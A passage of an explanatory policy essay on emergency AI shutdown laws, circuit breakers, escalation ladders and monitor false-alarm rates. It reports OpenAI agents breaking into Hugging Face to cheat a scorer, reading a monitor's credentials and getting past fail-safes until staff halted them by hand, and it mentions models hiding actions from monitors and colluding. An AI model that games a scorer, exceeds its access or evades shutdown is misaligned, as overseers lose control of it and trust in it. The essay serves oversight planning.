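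| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | Not binding, with a bill drafted |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft only |

None of these powers exists yet. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise he will have to introduce it again. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants California's legislators to act within 30 days, before he leaves office.

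The AI Kill Switch Act has the latest trigger, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has happened. Some incidents it covers involve no harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, so an order could still come early. But the act would give officials no power if they only expected an attack.

The other triggers allow earlier action but depend on judgement. Bureau of AI objects that summaries of the California and SAFE AI proposals do not specify what evidence would be enough. This is a weakness against a deceptive system. The fictional committee in *AI 2027*, for example, would probably not have found the evidence it had compelling. A law can shorten the authorisation lag to hours without shortening the recognition lag.

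### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack.

The bill's wording makes that doubtful. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the term covers badly controlled tests.

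The bill might also have excluded OpenAI, because it covers a company only if the technology earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, OpenAI would have fallen outside the bill, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, was new in 2026 and another had not been released. If it means the whole GPT family, OpenAI would easily have qualified. The department could settle this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of companies and technologies. But it can't change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for tests.

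The bill as introduced would therefore probably not have covered the attack. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might test less if every result could lead to a shutdown. Congress could protect such tests by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California's advisers want independent checks through all stages of training, development and deployment. That would include the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

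For over a week, no one knew whose agents were responsible, so an order would have done little to stop the attack, but an early report might have done more.

### Accidents and adversaries

Officials with the power to act still need a plan. Gruetzemacher argues that the right plan depends on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it.

Many AI systems might accidentally cause harm by reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs did in the flash crash, or by competing for electricity until it runs out. The harm ends when somebody disconnects the systems from one another. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such accidents. Engineers install them in advance, they act automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

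Against an adversary, he recommends treating his classes of containment measures as an escalation ladder, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Each step up needs approval from someone more senior, and nobody reverses a step until checks show that the threat, including any hidden copies, is gone.

The two plans also need different preparation. Companies could install breakers now, as exchanges and reactors have, but the ladder needs a national-security framework that decides who may authorise what. Gruetzemacher would generally not let a breaker shut down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could be catastrophic, except in extreme cases where an AI system has already damaged people's ability to respond. He also suggests that operators who cannot reach anyone in charge may need a standing instruction to shut down. An AI system could easily exploit that instruction to cause a blackout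 by cutting the telephone lines.

The distinction is hard to apply at the start of an incident, when officials have the least information. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap and that a complex accident can look like a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately, but they did it to cheat a scorer rather than to escape human control. Responders could avoid some of the delay by making small, reversible halts in either case and working out the cause afterwards.

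Any plan also depends on the shutdown working. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and kept running until staff stopped it by hand. California's advisers would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require them to maintain that ability, but the only audit it prescribes comes after an emergency order. Regular timed drills would show beforehand whether a shutdown takes minutes or days.

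### What fast powers could cost

False alarms are a bigger problem when the real danger is rare. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and its monitor wrongly halts one harmless session in 10,000. That makes ten false halts a day, or 3,650 a year. If one session a year is dangerous, staff will see thousands of false alarms for each real one and may stop taking alarms seriously.

Requiring two monitors to agree, as reactors do with sensors, would cut the false halts to about one every 1,000 days if the monitors' mistakes were unrelated. It would also miss more dangerous sessions, because if each monitor caught 90 per cent of them, the pair would agree on only 81 per cent. Two monitors built from the same AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the reduction in false halts would be smaller.

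Ten needless pauses a day would hardly matter to a developer, but one needless shutdown of a model that hospitals rely on could lead to deaths. The harm from a shutdown can also spread, as it did on 9 August 2019, when automatic relays on Britain's grid cut off about a million customers to prevent a wider collapse. Electricity returned within 45 minutes, but some trains had shut themselves down and could restart only after a technician arrived, so rail delays lasted many hours.

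The AI Kill Switch Act asks the department to consider both this risk and making companies able to move services to a backup or an earlier model. Gruetzemacher adds that stocks of food and medicine and spare power supplies would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they would know the country could survive it. Preparing for the damage could also shorten the delay in authorising a shutdown.

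Emergency powers also invite abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyberattack and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. His objection about misuse is the stronger one, because a government could threaten to shut down a company that had displeased it, and emergency measures often outlast their causes. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

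The bill's protections include a report to Congress and court review, but it sets no date on which an order lapses. California's advisers would allow only the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and would end the order once the danger had passed. Anthropic's draft offers the most protection by requiring a judge's approval first, but it would also be the slowest. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents at once, but must apply to a court within seven days. As a compromise, a shutdown order could also take effect at once and expire unless a judge confirmed it within a set period.

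No order can recall an open-weight model, because anybody can download its files and run them. The bill lets the department consider how companies release their models, but it places duties on companies that sell access to them. A shutdown order would therefore work only until freely available models could do the same things. Based on AISI's past figures, that takes months rather than years. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has since warned that a self-copying AI worm could spread without data centres. An order to any one company would not stop such a worm.

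### Using AI to defend

Defenders could also save time by using AI themselves, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. Forethought warned in 2025 that governments are adopting AI too slowly and could be unable to keep up with the companies and systems they are supposed to oversee. A government without experience of AI might also adopt it during a crisis, with little time to check it.

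Michael Vermeer of RAND has suggested two more aggressive tools, which Gruetzemacher describes. One is an AI that would hunt down and delete a rogue system. The other is digital vermin that would multiply quickly and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Nobody has built either, and Vermeer doubts that the vermin could compete with a capable opponent. Gruetzemacher points out that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it pursued. Neither tool would cut a rogue system off from its infrastructure, so he would use them to finish it off after people had done that.

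The defending AI may be misaligned too. A system that watches a network for intruders needs access to all of it, which is what an intruder wants. OpenAI's agents read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had detected them. If the defender and the attacker were copies of one model, they might share hidden goals. In the *AI 2027* scenario, even rival systems secretly make a deal.

If governments refused to use AI for defense, people would be reading logs while an attack ran at machine speed. Governments would do better to use AI but limit what it can do. The system could be allowed to raise an alarm or pause a process, but only people could restart a process or grant new access. A misaligned system could still cause disruption by pausing processes needlessly, or fail to raise an alarm, but it could not use its position to extend its own control. Using models from different developers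 would help where their faults differed.

Officials would still want a last resort that does not depend on an AI system's judgement. Control rods fall into a reactor by gravity, and staff in Ukraine restored power in 2015 by working the switches by hand. A technician who can physically disconnect a data centre, and has standing permission to do so, gives a government a similar option.
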